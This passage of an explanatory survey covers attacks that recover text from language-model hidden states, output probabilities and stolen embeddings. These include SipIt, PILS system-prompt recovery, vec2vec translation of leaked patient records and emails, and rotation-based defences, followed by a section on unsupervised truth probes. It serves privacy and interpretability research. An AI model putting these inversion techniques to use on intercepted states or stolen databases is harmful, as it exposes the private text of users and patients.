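In *InversionView*, the letter-counting model's state at the colon seemed to keep the count and drop the letter. This is compatible with the theorem because the study ignored differences between activations below a threshold. If the theorem applies to that model, the letter is still present in those small differences. An activation's preimage is one prompt when the threshold is zero, but it may be a large set at a realistic threshold.

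### SipIt, one token at a time

A unique answer is no use to a decoder that cannot find it, and nobody can run a model on 10^47 prompts. SipIt avoids this by using the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so a decoder that already knows the earlier tokens has just one unknown left. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with an empty prefix.
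2. Choose a token from the vocabulary, add it to the prefix and run the model up to the layer in question.
3. Compare the resulting state with the observed one. If they match within a small tolerance, keep the token. If not, try another.
4. Move to the next position and repeat.

Take the toy model with w = 0.51 and the prompt "Maria left her keys". The decoder knows w and observes the states 1.00, 2.51, 4.28 and 6.18. It tries the words in order and stops at the first match:

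| Position | Observed state | Maria | left | her | keys | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | | 1 |
| 2 | 2.51 | 1.51 | 2.51 | | | 2 |
| 3 | 4.28 | 2.28 | 3.28 | 4.28 | | 3 |
| 4 | 6.18 | 3.18 | 4.18 | 5.18 | 6.18 | 4 |

This takes 10 trials. The worst case is 4 × 4 = 16 trials, compared with 256 for trying whole prompts. In general, a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of size |V| takes at most T·|V| trials instead of |V|^T. For a 20-token GPT-2 prompt, that is about a million trials instead of 10^94.

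SipIt usually needs to try far fewer tokens, because it uses the model's weights to choose candidates. It replaces the unknown token with an adjustable vector, calculates which change to that vector would bring the predicted state closer to the observed one, and tries the token whose vector is nearest to the result. On GPT-2 Small, 20-token prompts took an average of 28 seconds on one graphics processor. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every prompt but took about 65 minutes. In Llama-3.1-8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, the search tried only about 270 of the 128,255 tokens at each position, though a 10-token prompt still took about nine minutes.

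The prompt does not have to resemble ordinary writing. SipIt perfectly recovered 100-token sequences of random tokens, taking 107 seconds compared with 129 for Wikipedia text. A decoder that filled gaps with typical phrases would have failed on random tokens, so SipIt's output comes from the hidden states and the model's weights alone.

### The last state alone

The theorem concerns the last state, but SipIt needs all of them. In the toy model, a decoder with only the final number, 6.18, would have to consider whole prompts, and small errors would matter much more. The scrambled prompt ends at 6.19, so rounding to one decimal place makes the two identical. With every state available, the candidates at each position are 1.00 apart, so they remain distinct after the same rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from only the last state to future work.

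A text is much harder to recover from a single hidden state than from the states at every position. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes two decoders trained to reconstruct 32-token texts from GPT-2 Small's hidden states. The decoder given the state at every position reproduced 94% of the texts exactly, while the one given a single state reproduced none exactly and got about 8% of the tokens right.

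In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) did better with a single state by using a large language model as the decoder. They trained a small adapter on 640,000 Wikipedia passages paired with their last states, so that the decoder could process a state like a few tokens of text. The decoder recovered roughly half the tokens of 16-token passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ROUGE-1 score (on a scale of 0 to 1) fell from about 0.60 for 8-token passages to 0.36 for 64-token ones. The decoder recovered topics better than details. For example, it reconstructed a passage about 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards as one about 14 films submitted to the 80th.

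When Zhao and colleagues trained the adapter on states paired with unrelated passages, its scores fell sharply, so guessing from typical Wikipedia text cannot fully explain its original scores. If the theorem holds for these models, the state still contains the missing details, and the decoder has not learned to extract them.

### Rounding, noise and missing weights

The amount of error that still allows a state to be identified depends on the distance to its nearest neighbour. If the two closest states in a set are a distance m apart, a state with an error smaller than m/2 is still closer to its original than to any other state in the set. SipIt has the same guarantee at each position, where m is the distance between the two closest candidate states at that position.

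Rounding each of a state's d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ produces a total error of at most √d·δ/2, so it causes no collisions if δ < m/√d, where m is the smallest distance between any two states. Llama-3.1-8B's states have 4,096 numbers, and the closest pair in its last layer was 0.620 apart, so a step below 0.620/64 ≈ 0.0097 causes no collisions among those prompts. Coarser rounding may also be safe, since the errors rarely combine in the worst way.

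von Strauss tested this on the chat version of the same model. Rounding its states to 8 bits produced no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers. The rounding step depended on the largest value in each layer, so a few outlying coordinates could make it coarse for all the others. Rounding the weights is a different matter, because the model still produces finely graded states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights.

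Noise has a similar effect to rounding. In *What Does the Server See?* (2026), SipIt's recovery score fell from 99.7 to 90.6 when the researchers added Gaussian noise to the states. A rival attack, ActInv, matched both scores in less than a sixth of the time. When an attack has a fixed budget, its results also depend on the text. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports that one attack on GPT-2's states after six layers recovered every token of some template-based clinical notes, but only 65% of the tokens in code and 63% in Wikipedia text. Template-based notes are easier to guess even without the states.

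SipIt's most demanding requirement is the weights of every layer between the input and the observed states. A company that runs a model has these weights, as does anyone who intercepts states from a model with public weights, but an outsider facing a private model does not. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) considers a user who runs the first few layers privately and sends the resulting states to a server to finish the calculation. The server lacks those layers' weights, so to recover the tokens it has to train a decoder on pairs of tokens and states. A simple decoder identified about 44% of tokens when the user ran three layers privately and about 35% when the user ran eight. The researchers had only about 1,100 pairs, and they expect a decoder with more data to do better.

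Slightly wrong weights should act like noise. If someone has fine-tuned a model since its public release, a decoder using the public version would predict slightly wrong states, but it could still identify each token as long as the errors stayed below half the separation between candidate tokens' states.

### A gradient search that can fail

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied a search that tries only part of the vocabulary. Like SipIt, their method works through GPT-2 Small's last-layer states one position at a time, adjusting a continuous vector until its predicted state approaches the observed one. SipIt tests real tokens throughout the adjustment, whereas their method waits until the adjustment ends, then tests a limited number of the nearest tokens and uses the nearest one if none matches.

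With 1,000 adjustment steps and up to 2,000 candidates, the method recovered 66.9% of 10-token web prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, about a fifth of the vocabulary, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the wider choice of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with the original 2,000 candidates recovered about 84% in another test. On the same 100 prompts, SipIt recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more thorough version of their method recovered 96% at about 31 seconds per token. The hidden states still determined the prompts that the method failed to recover, so the search was at fault.

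Most of the errors were in the most common tokens, including "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Many of these tokens have very similar vectors in GPT-2, so a small error in the adjustable vector leads to the wrong token. The method recovered names, numbers and technical terms more reliably because their vectors are more distinctive. This makes the privacy risk greater than if the errors had been mostly in names, because a reader can usually fill in a missing "the" but not a missing name.

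An attacker using this method can also check whether it has worked without knowing the original text, using only the model's weights and the observed states. After choosing a token, the attacker runs it through the model and measures how far the resulting state is from the observed one. For correct prompts, the accumulated error stayed around 10^−11. After a wrong token, it jumped and kept growing because every later prediction used the wrong prefix. By the end of the prompt, the error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for incorrect prompts than for correct ones.

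### Hidden states from next-token probabilities

An outsider may be able to obtain part of this information without any access to a model's interior. A language model turns its final hidden state h into a score for each token by multiplying h by that token's row w_i in the output matrix. It then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(w_i·h) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(w_j·h) over all tokens j. Taking logarithms gives log p_i = w_i·h − log Z. Since Z is the same for every token, subtracting the value for a reference token, number V, removes it:

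log p_i − log p_V = (w_i − w_V)·h.

Each token's probability therefore gives one linear equation about h. If h has D numbers, D + 1 probabilities give D equations, which are generally enough to determine it. Solving them for h requires knowing the output matrix. Someone without the matrix still has all the information in h, but in unknown coordinates, as in the rotation example, except that the axes may also have been stretched and tilted.

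*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) presents PILS, an attack that aims to recover a hidden prompt from the probabilities a model assigns as it writes its reply. Some commercial services let customers raise the score of any token. A customer can work out a token's probability by finding how large a boost makes the model select it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier attack needed 100,277 probabilities per step, one for each token in the vocabulary, while PILS would need about 4,600.

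The attacker cannot use SipIt here, having neither the model's weights nor the hidden states for the prompt's tokens. For PILS, Nazir and colleagues instead trained a second network on 2 million prompts, each paired with the sequence of compressed probabilities from the model's reply. It exactly recovered 51% of similar prompts to Llama 2 Chat, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. A version that used only the first step of the reply recovered 24%. Some of the gain from later steps comes from the reply's text, which often repeats or paraphrases the prompt.

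Recovery varied with the kind of prompt and the model. With Llama 2 Chat, PILS exactly recovered 60% of requests for code but only 13% of a set of conversational prompts, neither of which was in its training data. With Llama 3 Instruct, a newer model, the rates were 22% and 5%, although that version of PILS was trained on fewer steps. System prompts, the hidden instructions that developers give a chatbot, were much harder to recover, with BLEU scores of about 8 and 11 out of 100 on two collections. PILS also adapted poorly to models it was not trained on. When Nazir and colleagues applied a version trained on Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, it did worse than a method that read only the reply's text. Removing the option to boost tokens would block this way of collecting probabilities.

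### Running a model in secret coordinates

A user with a model's public weights could avoid revealing the model's ordinary hidden states by rotating them. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga et al., 2026) proposes ConjFormer, a system in which the user's device turns each token into a vector, applies a secret rotation and sends the result to a server. The server holds a matching rotated copy of the model, runs all its layers and returns a rotated final state. The device reverses the rotation and chooses the next token.

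For a layer that multiplies its input X by Wᵀ, the user uploads Ŵ = OWUᵀ, where O is a second secret rotation. As in the earlier rotation example, the rotated weights cancel the rotation of the input, so the server obtains XWᵀOᵀ, the correct output rotated by O. Standard normalisation would break this scheme because it scales each coordinate separately, so Yukhimchuk and colleagues replace it with a version that scales the whole vector by one factor. When they trained models from scratch, this change raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by between 0.1% and 2%.

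Without the rotation, a server could guess each token by comparing the vector it received with the public model's token vectors. In tests on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, the true token was among the server's ten best guesses more than 35% of the time. With the rotation, this figure was at most 1.3% for the attacks that Yukhimchuk and colleagues tried. The server had both the public weights and the rotated ones, and those attacks searched for the rotation that best aligned them.

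The protection also depends on private fine-tuning. A rotation preserves each vector's length, and the lengths of the public token vectors are nearly all different. If the user had kept the public vectors, the server could have identified almost every token by length alone. Yukhimchuk and colleagues therefore had the user retrain the model on medical abstracts and keep the new token vectors and output matrix secret. They chose a high learning rate because the alignment attacks worked better when the weights were close to the public ones.

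After the rotation, the server can also still see repeated tokens, distances between vectors, and the attention scores, which measure how strongly each position draws on the others. In one possible attack, which Yukhimchuk and colleagues compare to breaking a substitution cipher, the server collects the attention scores that each rotated token produces and matches them to known tokens. Further fine-tuning would change the scores and force the server to start again.

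They also warn that reusing a rotation, or letting the server learn the text of some prompts, may allow stronger attacks than the ones they tested. For each token it knows, the server has the rotated vector and can estimate the original using the public model. For GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 numbers, 768 exact pairs would generally be enough to determine the rotation. Fine-tuning makes the estimates inexact, but a server that sees many prompts under the same rotation could collect far more than 768 pairs. A server that recovered the rotation could undo it for every prompt the user had sent with the same key.

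## Matching embeddings from an unknown encoder without paired examples

Someone who steals a search system's database may have a million embeddings without knowing which encoder produced them. They can't use vec2text, which requires querying that encoder, or ALGEN, which requires leaked pairs of texts and embeddings to fit its matrix. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec for this situation. The attacker knows only roughly what the database contains, such as English prose, and picks another encoder that they can query freely. Vec2vec learns to translate the stolen embeddings into the known encoder's coordinates, where existing attacks can work on them. It trains only on two sets of embeddings, one from each encoder, computed from different texts.

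### Matching points by shape

In the earlier rotation example, an encoder gave a recipe the coordinates (3, 1) and a thank-you note (1, 2). Add a rude restaurant review at (4, −2), and suppose that this is the encoder the attacker knows. The unknown encoder produces the same coordinates turned 90 degrees anticlockwise. The attacker receives its three vectors in no particular order and measures the distances between them:

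| Vector received | Distances to the other two |
|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | 2.24 and 5.00 |
| (2, 4) | 3.16 and 5.00 |
| (−1, 3) | 2.24 and 3.16 |

In the known encoder, the recipe is 2.24 from the note and 3.16 from the review, and the note and the review are 5.00 apart. Among the stolen vectors, the two shorter distances both involve (−1, 3), so it must be the recipe. The note must then be (−2, 1), which is 2.24 from the recipe, and the review must be (2, 4), which is 3.16 from it. These three matches determine the turn, so the attacker can undo it for any other vector. For example, a stolen vector at (0, 2) turns back to (2, 0), which represents a text that is somewhat about food and neither polite nor rude.

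If the triangle were equilateral, the vectors would all be the same distance apart, so all six ways of assigning the texts to them would fit perfectly. Only one would be correct, and more precise measurements or a longer search would not help identify it.

Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, showed this with colours. They simulated nine colours spaced evenly around a colour wheel and tried to match two versions of the set using distances alone. Raising the number of search attempts from 5 to 320 barely reduced the average error, whereas nine irregularly placed points matched reliably even with the fewest attempts. They also tried to match one half of the units to the other half in each of 93 representations from 12 image models. With the evenly spaced colours, 75% of the matches were badly wrong, compared with 2% for nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry.

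A cloud of embeddings has many more points and dimensions than the earlier food-and-politeness cloud, but it too must have no symmetry. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* illustrates how uneven data remove the symmetries of a sphere. One dense patch rules out every rotation except those about the axis through its centre. A second patch away from that axis rules out those rotations but leaves one reflection, which a third patch off the mirror plane removes. Ordinary collections of text should be uneven enough, since some subjects are far more common than others. However, the loss functions of many encoders reduce this unevenness by pushing embeddings to spread evenly over a sphere.

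The two clouds must also come from similar kinds of text. In the toy example, both encoders had processed the same three texts. A real attacker has different texts on each side, so they must match whole regions of the clouds, such as those for cooking or football. If the stolen database held only contracts and the attacker's own texts were all recipes, the clouds would have different shapes and the best fit between them might be meaningless.

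### How vec2vec learns to translate

Vec2vec's translator consists of five small networks. An input adapter for each encoder (A₁ for the unknown one, A₂ for the known one) converts embeddings into a shared space. A common network, T, processes them there, and an output adapter, B₁ or B₂, converts the result into one encoder's coordinates. For a stolen embedding x, the translation F₁ and the reconstruction R₁ are

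F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))) and R₁(x) = B₁(T(A₁(x))).

F₂ and R₂ do the same for the known encoder's embeddings. Four losses train the networks together:

- The adversarial loss makes the translated cloud resemble the real one. Extra networks called discriminators learn to distinguish translations from genuine embeddings, while the translator learns to produce vectors that they misclassify. Two more discriminators do the same job in the shared space, where the vectors from both encoders should be indistinguishable. This loss aligns the clouds as wholes. A translator that swapped recipes with football reports could still satisfy it, as long as the overall cloud looked right.
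- The reconstruction loss, ‖R₁(x) − x‖², requires an embedding to survive a trip into the shared space and back.
- The cycle-consistency loss, ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖², requires an embedding to survive translation into the other encoder's coordinates and back again. This stops the translator from discarding information, but it would still permit the swap if F₂ reversed it.
- The vector-space-preservation loss compares the dot products between pairs of translated vectors with those between pairs of untranslated ones. For vectors of equal length, the dot product determines the distance, so this loss keeps similar texts close together. It penalises any swap that changes the shape of the cloud.

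Jha and colleagues tested how much these losses contribute on one pair of encoders. The full method ranked the right vector first for 91% of texts. Removing the preservation loss, the cycle-consistency loss or the discriminators in the shared space reduced this to zero.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, likewise found that matching distributions and cycle consistency were not enough. They worked with embeddings from three image models and used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Training with cycle consistency and no pairs gave a translation score of 0.07, compared with 0.73 for training on pairs. Pairing 1% of the data was enough to raise the score to 0.73. They did not use a loss that preserves distances.

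### How close the translations come

For the main experiments, Jha and colleagues embedded a million 64-token passages with one encoder and a million different passages with another. Both sets came from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. Adversarial training is unstable, so they trained from several random starting points and kept the best result. An attacker would need a way to recognise a good run without knowing the true matches.

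To test a translator, they embedded new texts with both encoders, translated the first set of vectors and checked whether the nearest vector in the second set came from the same text. They tried all 20 ordered pairs of five encoders. Three of these (GTE, E5 and Stella) build on the same language model, BERT, while GTR and Granite build on others. The percentages matched correctly were:

| Test texts | Size of the set | Different base models (14 pairs) | Both based on BERT (6 pairs) |
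|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100 | 99–100 |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100 | 91–100 |
| Patient records | 8,192 | 1–60 | 46–100 |

The BERT pairs are weak evidence of how well vec2vec works, because their vectors matched 99% to 100% of the time on Natural Questions without any translation. The pairs with different base models are a better test, because their untranslated vectors did no better than chance. Vec2vec did very well on the kind of text it was trained on and much worse on patient records. Even in the worst case, the right record ranked about 1,414th out of 8,192 on average, compared with about 4,096th for random guessing.

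The average cosine similarity between a translated vector and the true one was between 0.74 and 0.92 on Natural Questions. However, even a wrong vector can have a high cosine similarity to the right one, because all embeddings from one encoder share a large component, their average. From Granite to GTE, for example, vec2vec scored 0.87 and matched 95% of texts, while a rival method scored 0.85 and matched practically none.

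Translation also failed between some encoders. Translating between GTE and CLIP, an encoder trained on images as well as text, produced practically no correct matches in either direction. CLIP's best result was 72% correct matches, for translation into Granite's coordinates.

### Patient records and corporate emails

Jha and colleagues then tried to extract information from the translated vectors. The patient records came from the hospital database MIMIC-III and again had invented names. Each record had labels drawn from 2,673 disease descriptions. The researchers embedded every description with the known encoder, found the ten closest to each translated record and counted a success if at least one was among the record's labels.

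When the two encoders had different base models, the success rate was 9% to 36% for translated vectors and 3% to 20% for untranslated ones. With the true embeddings, it was 76% to 100%, so translation lost most of the medical information that this method can find. For the six BERT pairs, the untranslated vectors worked better than the translated ones. The method identified some conditions that never appeared in vec2vec's training texts, such as alveolar periostitis, an inflammation around a tooth socket.

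Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 50 Enron emails and turned the translated vectors into text with ZSInvert. With the best pairs of encoders, the output revealed something about as many as 80% of the emails, according to a language-model judge. An email about an expense report awaiting approval yielded a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement", and a list of trades sent to someone called John yielded a line about future transactions and "John G". Some outputs contained company names, dates and lunch orders. The 80% includes emails that leaked only a little information, so it is not comparable with vec2text's exact-match rates.

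The size of the translation errors helps explain why the texts are so vague. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.80 are √(2 − 2 × 0.80) ≈ 0.63 apart. In the earlier noise experiment on GTR, an error of about 0.28 destroyed most of vec2text's accuracy. A translation can therefore be close enough to pick the right text out of thousands but too inaccurate to recover its wording.

### A linear version and a rerun

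Adversarial training turns out to be unnecessary. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced it with a procedure close to the triangle example:

1. Centre each cloud on its average and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Divide each cloud into 20 clusters and calculate how similar the cluster centres are to one another.
3. Pair the clusters of one cloud with those of the other so that the two tables of similarities agree as closely as possible. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new clusters, 30 times in all.
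4. Describe each embedding by its similarities to the paired centres. Match it provisionally with the average of the 50 embeddings in the other cloud that have the most similar descriptions.
5. Fit a rotation to these provisional pairs, apply it, find each vector's new nearest neighbours and fit again. Repeat until the result settles.

The clusters serve as the triangle's corners, and averaging over many neighbours makes up for the lack of identical texts. Dar used 60,000 texts from Natural Questions and set aside 8,192 for testing. For all 20 encoder pairs, the procedure matched between 96% and 100% of the test texts correctly. It took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a GPU. The procedure was reliable except on GTR and GTE, where it often settled on a worse solution with 20 clusters, so Dar used 30 for that pair.

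In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) reran both methods on Natural Questions and measured the average share of candidates that ranked above the true match, which is 0 for perfect matching and 0.5 for guessing. Mini-vec2vec averaged 0.0003 over ten encoder pairs, while vec2vec scored 0.41. The results may differ from the original experiments because Schnaus and colleagues averaged over random starting points, while Jha and colleagues kept the best run. The new results cast doubt on vec2vec's reliability but strengthen the case that text encoders share enough structure for matching without pairs.

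Schnaus and colleagues also matched image models to language models, with their own refinement of Dar's procedure. The average score was 0.154 (lower is better) on photographs and captions from the same collection. Their version usually found the right sort of scene but not the exact caption. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, scores 0.0006.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

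In 2024, Huh and colleagues suggested that encoders arrange texts in the same shape, despite their different designs and training data, because they all model the same world. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the representations of neural networks become more alike as the networks grow, even between image and language models, and converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Jha and colleagues hold a stronger form of the hypothesis, limited to networks trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, such as text. They propose that these networks share enough structure for someone to learn to translate between their embeddings without paired examples.

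The successes of vec2vec and mini-vec2vec are the most direct evidence for the strong form, though they cover a narrow range of models. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* notes that recent matching methods mostly concern encoders whose loss functions place embeddings on a sphere. Models trained with other losses may stretch or bend their representations, so that ordinary distances no longer agree between models.

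*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* proves an idealised version of the original hypothesis. A JEPA is a network that learns by giving similar embeddings to related inputs. The theorem covers JEPAs whose related inputs are two observations of one scene, such as two photographs or two captions. If an image JEPA and a text JEPA train on the same pairs of scenes, they learn the same embedding up to a rotation. The proof assumes a finite world, perfect training and a solution that is unique apart from rotations. The paper suggests that ordinary language models match image models only partly because they learn from two parts of a single document instead. The nearest neighbours in its 109-million-parameter text encoder matched those in an image model more closely than a 72-billion-parameter language model's did (0.184 against 0.154).

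Some of the original evidence for convergence may come from the way researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that a standard similarity score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), rises with the number of dimensions even for unrelated data. Reporting only the best-matching layers inflates it further for deeper models. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belonged to which image and measuring how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a score that only checks whether two models agree on each item's nearest neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances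 between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for picking the best layers can remove the trend in CKA, which leaves open whether the overall shape converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tests relations and distances separately, both among near neighbours and across the whole cloud, and concludes in favour of shared relations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more similar before training (CKA 0.864) than after it (0.612), so part of the similarity between models may reflect their common design rather than the world they describe.

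These criticisms mostly concern whether models become more alike as they improve, and the strongest one is based on comparing images with text. An attacker only needs two text encoders that are already similar enough, and the experiments on Natural Questions show that such encoders exist. The criticisms do weaken the claim that all good encoders will be this similar.

There is less evidence about texts in different languages. Multilingual language models give similar representations to a sentence and its translation in their middle layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this with artificial languages that share abstract rules but differ in their surface rules. The similarity was greater when the languages were more closely related. The paper distinguishes similar neighbourhoods from shared coordinates, and the shared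 coordinates appeared only when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed languages. An attacker whose texts are in a different language from the stolen ones would therefore probably do better if the two languages were related, although the theory concerns languages within one model, not separate encoders.

### Matching people's brain responses

*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla, May 2026) applied the same idea to people. It used functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which track brain activity through changes in blood flow, from eight people who had each viewed up to 10,000 photographs as many as three times. Most of the photographs were different for each person. The researchers learned the alignment using only the responses to these photographs, then tested it on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen.

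They first trained a separate encoder for each person, using no image model and no data from anyone else. The encoder gave more weight to parts of the brain that responded consistently and learned to produce similar embeddings each time the person saw the same photograph. They then matched each pair of people with Dar's procedure, allowing only rotations and reflections. The result depended on the random starting point, so they generated ten candidate mappings for each ordered pair and chose the set that was most consistent across all eight people. In a consistent set, mapping from person A to B and then to C should give nearly the same result as mapping directly from A to C.

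Each trial used one person's response to a test photograph to find another person's response to the same photograph among 515 candidates. The correct response had an average rank of 2.70, compared with 258 for guessing, and ranked first 78% of the time. Combining all the rotations into one shared coordinate system improved the average rank to 2.11 and the share of first places to 82%. For comparison, a rotation fitted to as many as 485 photographs that both people had seen achieved an average rank of 1.68 and ranked the correct response first 88% of the time.

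The choice among candidates mattered. When Schnaus and colleagues reran the method and averaged over random starting points, it scored 0.035, which would put the right photograph about 19th out of 515. They argue that nobody can pick the best run without knowing the correct matches. The consistency check partly solves this problem, but it needs at least three sets of data.

All eight encoders had the same design and training objective, which may have produced some of the shared geometry. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge this and note that good retrieval does not prove that distances are the same across people. The method also depended on unusually clean recordings with repeated viewings.

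### What the attacker still has to know

Vec2vec needs neither paired examples nor access to the unknown encoder, but the attacker still needs a reference encoder and a rough idea of what the hidden texts are like. The reference encoder is needed to interpret the translated coordinates, because distances between embeddings don't determine what the coordinates mean.

The reference encoder must also arrange texts in much the same way as the unknown one, and the attacker has no sure way to check this. Across data from seven fields, Schnaus and colleagues found that CKA accounted for 69% of the variation in how well matching worked. But calculating CKA requires paired examples, so an attacker without them cannot use it to predict whether an attack will succeed.

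It is unclear how much an attacker must know about the texts. In the main experiments, both sets of embeddings came from the same collection of texts, which is the most favourable case. In the test on patient records, the translator had already learned from many of the unknown encoder's embeddings of Wikipedia text. That makes the test less realistic, because someone who stole a hospital's database would have only embeddings of patient records, and would probably need other medical texts to run through the reference encoder. Schnaus and colleagues ran the closest test of such a mismatch, using photographs from one collection and captions from another. The average score worsened from 0.154 to 0.236, which is still much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

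The attacker also needs many vectors. Using a million embeddings from GTR, Jha and colleagues matched 92% of texts with a million embeddings from GTE, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000. Dar's version worked with about 26,000 on each side. A few known pairs can make up for a weak similarity in shape between the two sets of embeddings. In one of the image and caption tests, most other methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to do as well as Schnaus and colleagues' method did with none, and that method improved further with only a handful.

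This kind of matching also threatens databases that protect their embeddings with a secret rotation or reordering of the coordinates. Dar's procedure can treat rotated embeddings as the output of another unknown encoder. If the attacker knows which encoder the database used before the rotation and can find similar texts, the attacker's embeddings of those texts should form a cloud with almost exactly the same shape as the database's.

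## Searching for a truth direction without labels

Sometimes a decoder needs to recover only one fact about a text, such as whether a language model treats it as true. The usual tool is a probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false. These labels reflect what people believe, and people can't supply them for questions they can't answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in a model's hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. Instead of labels, CCS uses the logical rule that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no.

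### How CCS works

1. Take a set of yes-or-no questions and write two versions of each, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". One version must be true and the other false, but the decoder need not know which.
2. Run both versions through the model and record the hidden state at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state.
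4. Fit a linear probe that turns each state into a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the version is true. Call the two probabilities for a question p⁺ and p⁻.
5. To answer a question, average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The answer is yes if the result is above 0.5.

To see why step 3 matters, suppose each hidden state has two numbers. The first is 5 if the text ends in "Yes" and −5 if it ends in "No". The second is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. "Are cats mammals?" then gives (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and "Is Lisbon in Spain?" gives (5, −1) and (−5, 1). A probe could satisfy the rule of logic perfectly by using only the first number and labeling every "Yes" version true. The average "Yes" state is (5, 0) and the average "No" state is (−5, 0). Subtracting each average from its own group leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the first question and (0, −1) and (0, 1) for the second, so only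 the truth value remains. This works because the correct answers are mixed. If yes were correct for both questions, the averages would be (5, 1) and (−5, −1), and subtracting them would also remove the truth value.

In step 4, the probe learns to minimise the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make it zero, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards 0. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, then 1 − p⁻ = 0.8, so the first term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. The probe's answer is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, a fairly confident yes. The probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

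Swapping the two probabilities also gives a loss of 0.05, but changes the answer to no. The loss therefore can't be used to distinguish a truth detector from a falsehood detector. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one, which uses one bit of label information. They suggest that conjunctions could supply this bit instead, since "A and B" can't be true more often than A alone.

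### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models, including T5 and GPT-J, on ten datasets that covered film reviews, topic classification, story endings and common sense. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. The average accuracies for the other five were:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 62.8 |
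| Asking directly, with a threshold that makes half the answers yes | 67.2 |
| CCS | 71.2 |
| Probe trained on labels | 83.7 |

Moving the threshold closed about half of the gap between the model's own answers and CCS. More recent work suggests that moving it can matter even more. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from some premises, and it answered yes every time. The difference between its scores for "YES" and "NO" still ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a probe trained on labels. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's lead was less than one percentage point. On this logic task, most of the knowledge that seemed hidden could be read from the model's output scores, without access to its activations.

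Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with wrongly answered questions. This hardly affected most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results are weaker evidence than they seem that UnifiedQA represented correct answers internally when it gave wrong ones. A prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. CCS also stayed accurate only with states from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the prompt. With states from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

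A simpler method was nearly as accurate. It subtracts each "No" state from its "Yes" state and takes the direction in which these differences vary most, called the top principal component. This reached 70.1% without using the consistency rule, which suggests that most of the accuracy came from the pairs of texts.

### Why the loss does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues had motivated the loss by arguing that few features other than truth would satisfy it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies it perfectly. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has some property and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with

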